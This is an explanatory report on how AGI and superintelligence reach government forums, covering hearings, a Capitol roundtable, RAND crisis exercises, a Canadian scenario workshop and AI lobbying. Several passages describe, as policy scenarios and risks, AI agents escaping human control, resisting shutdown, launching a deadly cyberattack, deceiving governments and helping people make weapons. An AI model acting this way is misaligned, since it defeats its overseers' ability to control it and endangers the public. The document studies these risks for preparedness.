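# How discussion of advanced AI's future reaches government, military and civilian policy forums

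## What is being discussed, and in what kinds of forum

Governments, armed forces and international organisations now discuss AI systems that do not yet exist, or exist only inside the companies building them. Legislators question witnesses about these systems, defence officials plan for them, and diplomats discuss them at summits and at the United Nations. Few of these officials work on AI. They learn about it from think-tank papers, briefings, role-played emergencies and news of incidents. The forums where they discuss it have very different rules about who may speak, on what subjects and for what purpose.

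### What counts as advanced AI

"Advanced AI" means AI systems more capable than those in general use at the time of the discussion, so hearings in 2023 and 2026 could both concern advanced AI but cover quite different systems. American officials use the phrase in roughly this sense. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to prepare for systems "more advanced than any existing advanced artificial intelligence systems", according to *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI law. The phrase also appears in the title of *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on an order of that June. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the order has the National Security Agency and two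 other bodies develop a benchmark for deciding which new models belong to the "frontier", the most capable of their day. The benchmark will be secret, so outsiders will not be able to check how officials draw the boundary in this case.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a contested term for AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. DefenseScoop (2025), a defence technology news site, gave IBM's stricter definition, a system able to "match or exceed the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task". A system that could replace most programmers and analysts might meet the first definition but fail the second for years. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, complains that definitions are "all over the map". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2025), records sharp disagreement over whether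 AGI will arrive at all.

Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability in almost every cognitive domain. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, defines it as AI "more capable of intellectual tasks than 100% of skilled humans". The 100% figure comes from a scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, on which a system that matches the median skilled adult already counts as "competent" AGI. Superintelligence is therefore a higher level than AGI on the same scale, but many writers don't separate the two. *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Zweibelson, 2026), an article from the Marine Corps University Press, treats the words as synonyms, so an officer who takes AGI to mean a machine as able as a good staff analyst will badly misread it.

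On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order requiring federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence" or "AI", so in American documents since then the new term may not refer to anything more advanced than AI. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the order's wording. According to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's commentary, the new term keeps AI's existing legal definition for now. The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a new definition, which only Congress can enact. Trump has since announced that the Securities and Exchange Commission will make the term mandatory, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), but neither the commission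 nor the White House immediately supplied details.

The US government uses "Super Intelligence" as its word for AI in general, and often only two capitals and a space distinguish it from the older idea of superintelligence. Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) points out that this was already a term of art, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) notes that scientists reserve it for a level of ability well beyond current models. For example, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the leaders of six technology companies signed on the day of Trump's order to use the term, contains voluntary commitments on controls and audits for frontier models, according to Arnold & Porter.

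Officials have an immediate reason to care about AI's future, because many of their colleagues expect trouble from it within their own careers. In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, published a survey of 111 national security practitioners and policymakers (Mauro, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). The institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports that a third of respondents expected AI to escape human control irrecoverably within ten years, and 40% saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing 10 million people or more by 2050. The opinions of such a small group are poor evidence about what AI will do, but better evidence about what people in that profession are prepared to discuss.

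### Six kinds of forum

A forum is any standing or one-off setting where officials discuss policy, such as a committee hearing or a summit. The convener normally decides who is invited and has the first say over the agenda. The forum's powers determine whether the discussion can lead to a law, an instruction, a declaration or only a published paper.

Most legislative hearings produce only testimony, although legislatures can make law. On 25 March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, a policy research organisation, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked what the government would do if a company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of humans. No senator had to answer, but such a session is useful because it puts the question on the record, in front of people who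 write defence law.

Unofficial meetings have no powers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes one held in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025. The federation and the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning and grant-making organisation, brought together about 80 people, including two members of the House of Representatives. They met under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The federation then published a list of policy options, warning that individual participants had not necessarily endorsed them.

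Executive bodies and meetings between states fall between these two. Executive bodies can direct staff and money, while most meetings between states can only issue a text. The UN Security Council is the main exception, because its resolutions can bind every UN member. It could therefore act on AI, provided that none of its five permanent members vetoes the resolution.

| Kind of forum | Example | Convener | Participants | Kind of output |
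|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Senate cybersecurity subcommittee hearing, March 2025 | The subcommittee, part of the Armed Services Committee | Senators; witnesses such as Mitre | Testimony on the record, which may inform law |
| Executive or defence body | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, due by April 2026 | US Secretary of Defense, on the orders of Congress | Deputy secretary, deputy heads of the armed services, other senior officials | Department policy; a report to Congress |
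| Civilian international meeting | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | UK government | Governments, AI companies, researchers, civil society | Declaration without legal force |
| Military international meeting | Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, The Hague, February 2023 | Dutch government, with South Korea | Governments, armed forces, companies, academics | Call to action without legal force |
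| Security body | UN Security Council's first meeting on AI, July 2023 | United Kingdom, as president for the month | The 15 members, the Secretary-General, invited experts | Statements on the record; no resolution |
| Unofficial dialogue | Capitol roundtable, September 2025 | Federation of American Scientists and Future of Life Institute | About 80 people from government, research, industry and civil society | Published report with policy options |

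Some bodies fit more than one row. Trump announced the "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026. The Director of National Intelligence leads it, and its members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It is plainly an executive body, but it is harder to tell from the membership whether it deals with security or the economy.

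A forum's mandate defines what it may discuss and produce. Congress wrote the mandate of the Pentagon's steering committee into statute, setting its membership, six areas of work, a meeting at least every three months, a deadline for the report and an expiry date at the end of 2027. International meetings often have less detailed mandates, such as a UN resolution or the host's invitation. Many mandates also contain a scope exclusion, a clause or settled practice that keeps a subject out. If a forum's founders left military AI out of its mandate, a delegate who raises it may be told that it belongs in another forum, even if no other forum covers it.

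An outcome document is the text issued at the end of a meeting, usually without legal force. States may endorse it, or attend and speak without endorsing it. Negotiators often need wording that nearly everyone can accept, so the document tends to record only minimal agreement and can leave out matters that took up most of the day. When participants cannot agree on any text, the host sometimes issues a chair's summary on its own responsibility, which other governments can ignore more easily.

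Diplomats classify conversations by who takes part. Official dialogue (Track 1) takes place between governments, and the participants speak on instructions. In semi-official dialogue (Track 1.5), officials meet outsiders and take part in a private capacity, so they can try out ideas that their government may later disown. Unofficial dialogue (Track 2) involves only non-officials, and their conclusions affect policy only if some of them can get policymakers at home to listen afterwards. The Capitol roundtable looks like Track 1.5 in its mix of people, although diplomats generally reserve these labels for conversations between people from different countries.

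### How a subject gets onto the agenda

Agenda setting is the process by which some questions get officials' attention and others do not. The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of it in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three largely independent streams.

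In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something government should deal with. Statistics can bring this about, and so can a focusing event, a sudden, visible incident that moves an issue up the agenda. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists in agencies, universities and think tanks draft, criticise and revise, often for years before any minister asks for them. The political stream is the public mood, election results, pressure from organised interests and the preferences of whoever holds office. Action requires all three, and Kingdon thought that they came together only for short periods, which he called policy windows. He thought that much then depended on "policy entrepreneurs", people who have been waiting with a proposal and know whom to call.

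All three streams (problems, proposals and public mood) are active in the United States in 2026, but they lead in different directions. The survey of security practitioners suggests that many of them have noticed the problem. There are also many proposals. The Federation of American Scientists lists, among others, government capacity to test advanced systems independently and a coordination hub modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. Senator Bernie Sanders has sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence, with penalties that Tom's Hardware compares to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI, according to Hindustan Times, which presents the change of name to "Super Intelligence" as an attempt to improve the public mood. Public worry can put a subject on the agenda without settling the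 response, which could be to regulate the technology or to rename it.

Kingdon's scheme is easier to apply after a decision than before one, since almost any success can be redescribed as a moment when the three streams met. He also studied a single national government, whereas diplomats have no common electorate and no president who can push them to act faster. Where a forum works by consensus, one delegation can keep an item off the agenda even if all the others have noticed the problem and have a draft ready. For meetings between states, the forum's mandate deserves at least as much attention as the streams.

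### From the JASON report to an order from Congress

Official attitudes have changed a lot since January 2017, when JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, gave the Pentagon a study of AI that the department's research office had sponsored. *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* described AGI as a research area with few people and little money, whose visibility was "disproportionate to its size or present level of success". It found the enthusiasts among "futurists, science fiction writers, and the public". It advised the Pentagon to invest modestly in AGI and give serious support to human augmentation (AI that helps people do their jobs).

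The scientists reasoned that ordinary AI performs particular tasks, while AGI would pursue long-term goals of its own, and that progress in ordinary AI had brought no comparable progress towards AGI. They also did not accept that increasingly automated weapons were leading towards AGI. According to the Federation of American Scientists (2017), they called existing systems "not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals, and worried that the Pentagon's phrase "autonomous weapons" would confuse the public about this.

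The JASON study was advisory and drew on limited sources. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* quotes the study's caveat that all the briefings were unclassified and came largely from academics. Steven Aftergood, who first reported on the study, told Motherboard that JASON's work does not set policy but is "often influential" and gives officials a reality check. The study also conceded that AGI would matter to the department "if it were to advance significantly".

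In December 2025, Congress required the Pentagon, under Section 1535 of the annual defence authorisation act, to form a policy for AI systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" (AGI). The Pentagon must also analyse which technologies might lead to AGI and assess any efforts by adversaries to develop it. The section defines "artificial intelligence" and "innovation ecosystem" but not AGI, so officials must first decide what counts as AGI.

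The two texts contradict each other less than they seem to. JASON was advising on research investment, while Congress wanted a plan for systems that others might build. Somebody could consistently have favoured a small AGI research budget in 2017 and a planning committee in 2025, particularly since JASON had also recommended that the Pentagon keep knowledgeable staff to track the fastest-moving parts of AI. The change in attitude towards AI futurists is harder to explain. Zweibelson recalls that until recently strategists could "chortle and snort as AI futurists were escorted out of the room". He is one writer arguing a case, but the dismissive passages in the JASON report are consistent with his recollection. By contrast, section 1535 makes the Deputy Secretary of Defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chairs of the planning committee.

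## How papers, roundtables and crisis exercises brief officials

Few of the officials who must now plan for AGI can judge claims about AI models for themselves. They need someone to turn those claims into questions they are used to answering, such as what to advise the president or which agency should act. Think tanks do much of this work by publishing short papers that sort the risks, holding closed meetings, and running crisis exercises in which participants act as officials facing an invented emergency.

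### RAND's five problems

Jim Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd, an engineer, published *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* in February 2025. Mitre had spent more than a decade at the Pentagon. In an interview with RAND, he described technologists who worried about AI models but were "a little out of their depth" on national security, and security specialists who did not know where the technology was going. He and Predd wanted to give both groups the same starting point. They did not predict whether or when AGI would arrive.

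Mitre went through the five problems in his Senate testimony a month later. AGI might suddenly give one country a "wonder weapon". His example is a system so good at finding holes in an enemy's computer defences that a single cyberattack removes the enemy's ability to strike back in kind. AGI might also shift the balance of power more gradually, as armed forces adopt it on a large scale. Mitre bases this on the history of military innovation, which suggests that adopting a technology matters more than making the breakthrough first. He expects this to affect long-standing military contests, such as hiding against finding and precision against mass.

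A third problem is that AGI could act as a "malicious mentor", explaining to non-experts each step in making a dangerous weapon. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but he thinks progress in related fields is lowering the practical barriers. AGI might also act independently in world affairs, beyond human control, and in the extreme case resist attempts to turn it off. Finally, the race to build AGI might start a conflict before anyone has succeeded, because governments act on what they believe a rival is about to have.

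Mitre and Predd's list of AI risks has items in common with many others, but it is more useful to a strategist because they argue that work on one problem can make another worse. Mitre gave RAND two examples. A crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project might keep the United States ahead, but it might also spur China to race, which would make the world less stable. A moratorium until researchers can control the technology would deal with the danger of a rogue AI, but another country might use the time to get ahead and turn AI into a weapon. Mitre repeated the warning in June 2025 to Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a US defence research programme. He also suggested that the senators use the five problems to check the Pentagon's next National Defense Strategy.

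Both examples depend on a guess about China. A moratorium would not give China the lead if China joined it, and an American crash programme would not start a race if China were already racing. Mitre's argument is a good reason to distrust any strategy that addresses only one of the problems, but an official who accepts it still has to work out which side effect is larger.

The list also leaves officials to settle a disagreement. If AGI produces a wonder weapon, the country that builds it first gains the most, so speed matters a great deal. If adoption matters more, the money should go into training, networks and procurement, and being a few months late is acceptable. Mitre avoided choosing by recommending steps that would help either way. He wanted security officials to understand the current technology, let military operators experiment with it, and have plans ready for events such as a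 loss of control or a Chinese lead.

Predd was still working on these disputes in *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which aims to turn "polarized debates" into concrete strategies. That aim suggests that a shared list of problems had not brought the two sides much closer.

### The Capitol roundtable

A paper reaches officials only if they read it, so think tanks also invite them to meetings. Two members of Congress, Democrats Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, attended a roundtable at the Capitol in September 2025. Other guests included specialists from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The Future of Life Institute, one of the two organisers, paid for the event and the report that followed. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the report gives its authors' views, not necessarily the funder's. A sponsor can still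 influence such a meeting by choosing its subject and guests.

The organisers circulated briefing papers beforehand. Oliver Stephenson of the federation wrote the one on AGI, which covered both sides of the main argument. Some experts expect AI systems to begin designing better versions of themselves, which would speed up progress and leave governments little time to adapt. Others regard AI as a "normal technology", comparable to electricity, that will spread slowly through society, and they expect diminishing returns from today's methods.

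According to the federation, participants' estimates of when AGI might arrive "varied widely". The report also records the view that AGI is too incoherent an idea, or too distant, to deserve policymakers' sustained attention. It nevertheless describes broad agreement that uncertainty makes early planning more important, and that the government should concentrate on "no-regrets" actions, those worth taking however the technology develops. That label is a little generous, because a new coordination centre needs staff and money that could be used elsewhere, and anyone who thinks AGI is decades away might regret the expense.

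The participants were more critical of the government's role. They thought existing work was fragmented and aimed mostly at today's systems. They also doubted the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI, which a US congressional commission had recommended in 2024. The original project was secret, centralised and under government control, while private companies around the world are developing AI, much of it in the open.

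The discussion of China complicates Mitre's example of a race. Speakers said that China's "AI Plus" policy concentrates on spreading AI through existing industries such as manufacturing and healthcare, and that AGI plays a smaller part in Chinese strategy than in Silicon Valley's. They thought competition between companies was driving the race more than competition between states. If they were right, an American crash programme could start the race that its supporters want to win. However, the speakers were relying on public information, and they also saw signs that the Chinese leadership was paying more attention to advanced systems.

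The federation's policy options include regular war games on misuse, loss of control and escalation, run by the Pentagon and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, among others. The federation also suggests secure channels for AI companies to report incidents without fear of punishment, and consulting allies before any major action affecting chip supply.

The Chatham House Rule probably helped officials speak frankly, but it makes the report hard to check. When the federation reports "broad agreement", a reader can't tell whether that means 75 of the 80 people in the room or most of one panel. The options are best read as proposals the federation made after listening to a well-informed group.

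### What benchmarks leave out

The clearest complaint at the roundtable was about measurement. Researchers usually track AI progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. A model's result on the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, shows how well it answers that kind of question. A security planner has other questions, such as whether the model could run a cyber operation for days without supervision, or let a beginner do work that used to require years of training. Two models with the same test score might differ greatly in these abilities.

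Participants therefore wanted to define AGI by what a system can do in the world. One speaker described it as millions of programmers limited "solely by compute" (available computing power), much like the example Mitre had given the Senate. Another focused on strategic effects and called sufficiently advanced systems "deception machines", which could leave governments and armed forces without reliable information for a long time. A third, more concerned with AI research itself, wanted the term to mean a system that could "automate the process of automation".

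These definitions would lead officials to watch different things. An agency that adopted the programmer definition would count data centres and chips. If deception is the main danger, intelligence analysts should look for changes in what adversaries publish and broadcast. Evidence that AI is automating AI research would appear first inside the companies, which the government has no default right to enter.

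The federation's own proposal combines several thresholds. Agencies would ask whether a system can automate a significant part of research and development, operate on its own over long periods, or contribute meaningfully to military or strategic decisions. For each threshold, they would choose observable signs that a system was getting close. The speakers expected the relevant abilities to arrive piecemeal, and separate thresholds would let planners respond to one without having to decide whether AGI has arrived.

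Words like "significant" and "meaningfully" will be harder to apply consistently than a benchmark that two laboratories can run and compare. Two agencies could argue for months about whether an AI system contributed meaningfully to a decision. Better tests would help. Stephenson's briefing paper cites METR's work on how long a task AI systems can complete, which is closer to the threshold about operating alone than an exam score is. Each new model would still have to be tested against the thresholds, and the participants thought that the government lacked the technical capacity to do this independently. Because the White House's benchmark for frontier models is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it will measure what the roundtable participants had in mind.

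### How a "Day After AGI" exercise works

Mitre told the senators that officials should have plans for an AI emergency. RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises simulate such an emergency to find out what the plans would have to contain. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains the exercises by arguing that the effects of AGI are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly by making policy in advance, that policy will probably develop in response to crises, and that preparing for those crises is therefore the most useful thing to practise.

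Each exercise lasts two hours and needs 10 to 16 people, who do not have to prepare. In the standard version, they play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, who chairs the meeting. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and players assume that politics, technology and known vulnerabilities are otherwise much as they are today.

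The first turn opens with intelligence reports and public information about a crisis. A specialist briefs the group and answers questions. The facilitator then takes the players through their objectives, the options their fictional staffs have drawn up, and the likely consequences. The players recommend what the president should do. In the second turn the scenario advances, usually with the crisis getting worse, and the group repeats these steps. At the end the facilitator asks the players what they now think of their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to identify what could have prevented it.

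Notetakers record the discussion. After several runs of a scenario with different people, RAND's analysts compare the notes and look for the judgements that decisions depended on, the capabilities players wished they had, and the "playbooks" (ready-made plans) they wanted. RAND keeps the format short so that it can repeat the exercise with many kinds of people.

By October 2025 RAND had held 52 runs across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play, according to its researcher Rich Girven. That is an average of 13 or 14 players per two-hour run. RAND has held many more since. An undated page, RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, puts the total at "hundreds" of simulations but gives no exact number or breakdown by scenario. The unit that runs the games pays for its work from operating income and philanthropic gifts, and donors have no influence over the findings, according to RAND's *Center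 for the Geopolitics of AGI*.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario about a race with China. In the first turn, US intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company announces that it has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI and asks for direct government support.

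The players first had to decide whether to believe two technical claims about how close AGI was. China's 12-month deadline implied one, and the company asking for help made the other openly. The players couldn't quickly check either claim, and they wanted the government to be able to. They also debated what was holding AI companies back. Many favoured investment and looser energy regulation, and some saw opportunities to give the companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

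The players disagreed mainly about the value of developing AGI first. Those who expected AGI to give its first owner an advantage recommended aggressive action, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider measures that would help American AI development but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the lead over China to reach an understanding with it. Mitre had described the same trade-offs.

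The definition of AGI can seem an academic matter at a roundtable, but it also affected what players wanted to tell the president. Predd and colleagues found that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had, which in turn depended on what they meant by AGI. Players' policy preferences could also influence their definitions, since someone who already favours confrontation has a reason to prefer an alarming one. Readers can't tell from notes of a discussion which influenced the other.

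### Robot Insurgency

Robot Insurgency is a crisis exercise about identifying an attacker. RAND ran it four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and the government does not know who did it. A week later in the scenario, the government learns that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack. The agents are spreading through computer systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories, for reasons nobody understands.

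In all four runs, the players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they thought the response would require a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought the United States would need to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first turn could ruin the response needed in the second.

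The players asked for a fast way to trace an AI-enabled attack to its source. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. All four groups wanted to counterattack the rogue AI but did not know how, and their ideas ranged from cutting off one data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They also wanted a prearranged back channel to Beijing and a list of infrastructure to disconnect first. In the two runs where players discussed the public, they disagreed about whether to encourage civilians to destroy dangerous machines, since people might wreck equipment that the government needed.

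In both scenarios, the players needed technical analysis at short notice, either to assess a company's claim to have built AGI or to identify the origin of an attack. They doubted that the government could supply it. Many of the Robot Insurgency players pointed out that most AI talent works in the private sector, so the government might need help from companies.

### Biological and cyber crises, and people outside government

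The scenarios in RAND's 2026 reports widen the range of crises. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) held ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI model generated, a pandemic follows, and several states and armed groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players disagreed about whether AI merely adds to existing biological threats or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people likely to misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. That would also help against a natural epidemic, so it fits the description "no-regrets" better than most of the proposals from the Capitol.

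RAND's European branch ran table-top exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mila, a Canadian research institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. The exercises were based on the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the government has publicly backed and funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a rival releases an equally capable model that has few safety restrictions and open weights, so anyone can download and run it.

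This design adds a political difficulty that the published American scenarios lack. Ministers who acted against FlowGPT's developer would be admitting their own mistake and damaging a company they considered a national asset. They had some leverage over that developer, but lost it with the open-weight model. The officials had no trustworthy way to evaluate the model themselves and relied on what the developer chose to tell them. They also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis, and concluded that governments should agree beforehand on thresholds for declaring one. Shamir and colleagues suggest that public funding and procurement could give governments leverage to obtain more information from developers.

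If companies hold most of the information and talent, they may also have to do some of the governing. *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) examines how business and civil society could reduce AI risks where governments are too slow. It combines observations from five RAND exercises with a review of earlier research and interviews with practitioners. This is a sensible use of the exercises, because a conclusion supported by all three sources depends less on how one scenario happened to unfold.

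### The Canadian exercise

The day after Mitre testified in Washington, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa. The Privy Council Office, the department that supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, hosted the event with the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. The full-day meeting followed the Chatham House Rule. Participants received a background paper in advance and explored possible futures in groups, at a slower pace than in RAND's two-hour crisis exercises.

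*AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, explains that the organisers built five scenarios for 2030 from three uncertainties: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the front. In one scenario, AI is at about its present level but easier to control. In another, it is much more capable but still short of AGI, and society has become vulnerable by depending on it. The other three involve superintelligence. In one of these, several rival powers each control a superintelligence, risking extremely fast and destructive war. In another, a single power controls the only one, risking worldwide tyranny. In the last, nobody can control it, which Cass-Beggs and da Mota regard as a threat to human existence.

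The main recommendation is that governments prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. Participants also suggested arms-control agreements between the leading AI powers, and safeguards to stop one company, leader or country from using AI to take control. The most far-reaching proposal was that governments prevent anyone in the world from developing AGI or superintelligence until the risk has been judged tolerable through a legitimate process.

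This goes much further than the requests in RAND's reports for better analysis and backup systems, partly because the methods differ. A group given a fictional week to respond to an attack will ask for tools, while a group that spends a day on the year 2030 has room to consider treaties. Canada's position may also matter, since it is not one of the leading AI powers and would give up less than they would under an agreement to limit them.

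The organisers chose scenarios that would illuminate "largely neglected risks", which helps explain why most of them contain superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota call the findings preliminary, say that the report is not meant to be authoritative, and warn that it does not necessarily reflect every participant's views. The Canadian government helped host the workshop, but that does not make the recommendations Canadian policy.

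### What an exercise can and cannot show

Exercises are good at revealing what a government lacks. For example, a player who tries to disconnect vulnerable infrastructure may discover that nobody in the real government has a list of it. The best-supported finding is that governments have trouble evaluating AI systems independently. It came up in Two Moonshots, in Robot Insurgency and among European officials working for other governments, and participants at the Capitol roundtable said much the same. However, RAND designed all these exercises, and several of its authors worked on more than one of them. Predd also co-wrote the five-problems paper, so agreement between the paper and the exercises is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources. Anyone with access could check this finding without an exercise by asking each agency how many people it employs to test AI models and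 what they are able to test.

Disagreements between players are also informative. In Two Moonshots, people who would confront China and people who would negotiate disagreed about the size of the first-mover advantage. Researchers can then study that factual question directly.

It is much harder to infer how real officials would behave. Smith and colleagues count the players in each run of Robot Insurgency:

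| Run | Current or former principals | Other current or former government staff | Senior analysts | Junior analysts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled 33 of the 50 places. Only the fourth run consisted entirely of people with government experience, and the third had no current or former principal. A junior analyst may well reason clearly about a cyberattack, but has never had to face the president or Congress after a wrong decision. The European sessions are stronger in this respect because senior officials filled every seat, though they too knew that nobody would die if they were wrong.

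RAND also chose its guests partly for their interest in AI. It began with offices that work on AI policy, added agencies that AGI might affect, and then followed recommendations from invitees and its own AI experts. This is a reasonable way to find knowledgeable players, but it probably leaves out many officials who think the subject is far-fetched, some of whom would take part in responding to a real crisis.

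The scenario determines much of a crisis exercise's result. In Robot Insurgency, an expert told players in the second-turn briefing that AI agents had escaped human control. The team chose to emphasise that risk because of its possible size, while acknowledging that it was unclear how it might arise. Because the event is written into the scenario, repeating the exercise cannot show that it is likely. Girven similarly says the aim is preparedness, not prediction. The format also encourages requests for new capabilities, since RAND set out to collect them and players did not have to pay for them. A group with a fixed budget might have asked for fewer.

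The exercise also had no control group. RAND made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs, so the four groups did not face exactly the same problem. A better comparison would give only some groups a working system for tracing attacks, then see whether they handled the crisis differently. Smith and colleagues propose something similar for later runs, in which players might have such a capability from the start.

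Evidence that an exercise changed a real decision is scarce. The Robot Insurgency report lists further exercises and analysis as its next steps. Neither it nor the published summaries of Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and the European sessions mention an agency that changed a plan or a budget. Officials might have made changes without publicising them, since a government would rarely announce that a game had revealed a weakness in its defences. Officials who have rehearsed an AI crisis might also think faster in a real one, but testing that would require comparing them with officials who have not.

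A forecasting workshop provides some indirect evidence that discussion may do little to change officials' minds. Its report, *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, compares participants' predictions before and after they discussed whether a US government project would build a certain kind of advanced AI. The first estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in the final ones (R² = 0.9). This statistic would miss a shift that everyone made together, but the report adds that most participants did not move far from their initial beliefs. The participants were forecasters and experts debating probabilities, and people may be more willing to change their minds about what to prepare for than about what will happen. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about expecting two hours of discussion to convert a sceptical official.

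In March 2025 Mitre asked senators who help write defence law to have contingency plans made for AGI, and in December Congress required the Pentagon to set up its steering committee. This sequence at most suggests that his request influenced Congress, since he was one of many people talking to it about AI that year.

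## How companies, funders, campaigners and incidents shape the agenda

Mitre was competing for senators' attention with people whose employers had a lot of money at stake. Washington lobbyists earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). AI companies and their investors now spend heavily on elections too. Donors, campaigners and the companies' own employees also try to influence what officials discuss, and sometimes an accident prompts officials to take up a subject.

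### Lobbying

The $130 million covers every kind of AI work, so probably only a small part of it concerned advanced AI. Microsoft, Meta and Google led the spending, but two younger companies that build some of the most capable models are catching up. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $1.97 million in the second quarter of 2026, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, spent $1.2 million, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026). Anthropic spent $210,000 in all of 2023, the year it began lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration*.

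This money pays for lobbyists who meet with policymakers. *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company's lobbyists worked on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other issues, and met members of both houses of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter, about one for every two members of Congress.

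Spending and headcounts measure effort but do not show who gets to speak to policymakers. Invitations and speaking time would be better evidence, but they are almost impossible for outsiders to count at closed meetings. The Capitol roundtable, for example, was held under the Chatham House Rule, so outsiders cannot work out who spoke most.

Some evidence suggests that sceptics and workers are missing from these meetings. In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025), Eryk Salvaggio, a fellow at the online magazine Tech Policy Press, compares attending a conference on AGI's dangers to attending a service for someone else's faith. Salvaggio's earlier article, *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* (2025), notes that labour unions have had little say over AGI even though its developers intend to transform work. These are one critic's impressions, but they fit with the fact that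 RAND chose players for its crisis exercises partly for their interest in AI.

### Election money

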